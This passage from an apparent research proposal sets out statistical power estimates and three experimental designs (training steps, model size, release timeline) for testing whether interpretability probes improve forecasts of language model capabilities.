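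Measuring the IPV requires a different calculation. Each test run gives one difference in score between the two forecasts. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain d at the 5% level (one-sided), a researcher needs about 6.2 · (s/d)² runs, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If the gain is half of s, 25 runs are enough. If it is a fifth of s, the test needs about 155. These have to be separate runs, because two hundred checkpoints from one run, or a thousand prompts on one checkpoint, share that run's random variation and provide much less evidence than as many separate runs would.

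### A design for each axis

The three designs below are proposals. The compute figures use the 6ND rule, with N for parameters and D for training tokens.

| Axis | Models | Cost | Outcome to forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training steps | 150 runs of a 14-million-parameter model on Pythia's recipe | About 4×10²¹ FLOP | Whether copying appears in the next 5,000 steps |
| Model size | 60 series of four sizes, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters | About 9×10²¹ FLOP | Whether the largest model can add three-digit numbers |
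| Calendar time | New open-weight releases | Little compute, but about three years | How much post-training raises a base model's scores |

The largest Delphi run used 10²³ FLOP, so each of the first two tests would use less than a tenth as much compute.

The first design uses copying because Baherwani and colleagues found that some small Pythia models never learn it. Some runs would therefore fail by chance, without researchers having to block learning. Researchers would fit both forecasts on 50 runs and test them on 50 more. The last 50 would use half the learning rate. Every 5,000 steps, each forecast would give a probability for every run that can't yet copy. One forecast would use behavior alone, and the other would also use the previous-token head and the attention scores before the softmax. Fifty test runs could detect a gain about one-third as large as its standard deviation across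 runs. A pilot should come first, because nobody knows how many runs would fail at this size. With 20 failures and no false alarms, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be 14%.

The test would count against internal metrics if the gain were close to zero at every lead time longer than one interval between evaluations, or if the gain disappeared at the new learning rate. Either result would fit the random-search account of attention heads.

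To forecast what a larger model will do before it exists, researchers have to measure the metric on smaller models. Each series of models would be trained on a different mixture of text, with 20 training tokens per parameter. The share of arithmetic would vary so that addition appears at different model sizes. The baseline forecast would use compute, the share of arithmetic, the loss on arithmetic tokens, and success rates with and without hints at 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The second forecast would add a probe that decodes the digits of the sum from those models' activations. Researchers would fit both forecasts on 30 series and test them on the other 30.

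If the loss on arithmetic tokens already predicts the largest model's success, the probe adds nothing. If a classifier on the answer scores gives the same gain as the probe, the information was available in the outputs. Starting with the 20 models that Wu and Wei probed would take less compute, because they are already trained. But they come from only five families, and a recipe that helps one member of a family probably helps the others, so this would be only a pilot.

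The calendar design is the hardest because each release gives only one data point, and outsiders can't probe closed models. When a developer publishes a new base model, researchers would measure its ordinary scores and the gap between what a probe can read and what the model answers correctly. They would register two forecasts of how much the post-trained version will gain, one from past gains and one that also uses the gap. Detecting an improvement of a third of its standard deviation would take about 56 releases, or nearly three years if 20 suitable models came out each year. (Developers often publish both versions on the same day, so the researchers would have to compute the forecasts by a frozen program before testing the second.)

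Internal metrics would fail this test if forecasts based only on past gains predicted the post-trained scores equally well. Passing would show only that the metrics reduce forecast error while the trend holds. The faster progress since 2024 is a single change in trend, and one event can't show whether a method predicts such changes. Developers could collect evidence faster because they train many intermediate models that they never release, and they could register a forecast before testing each one.
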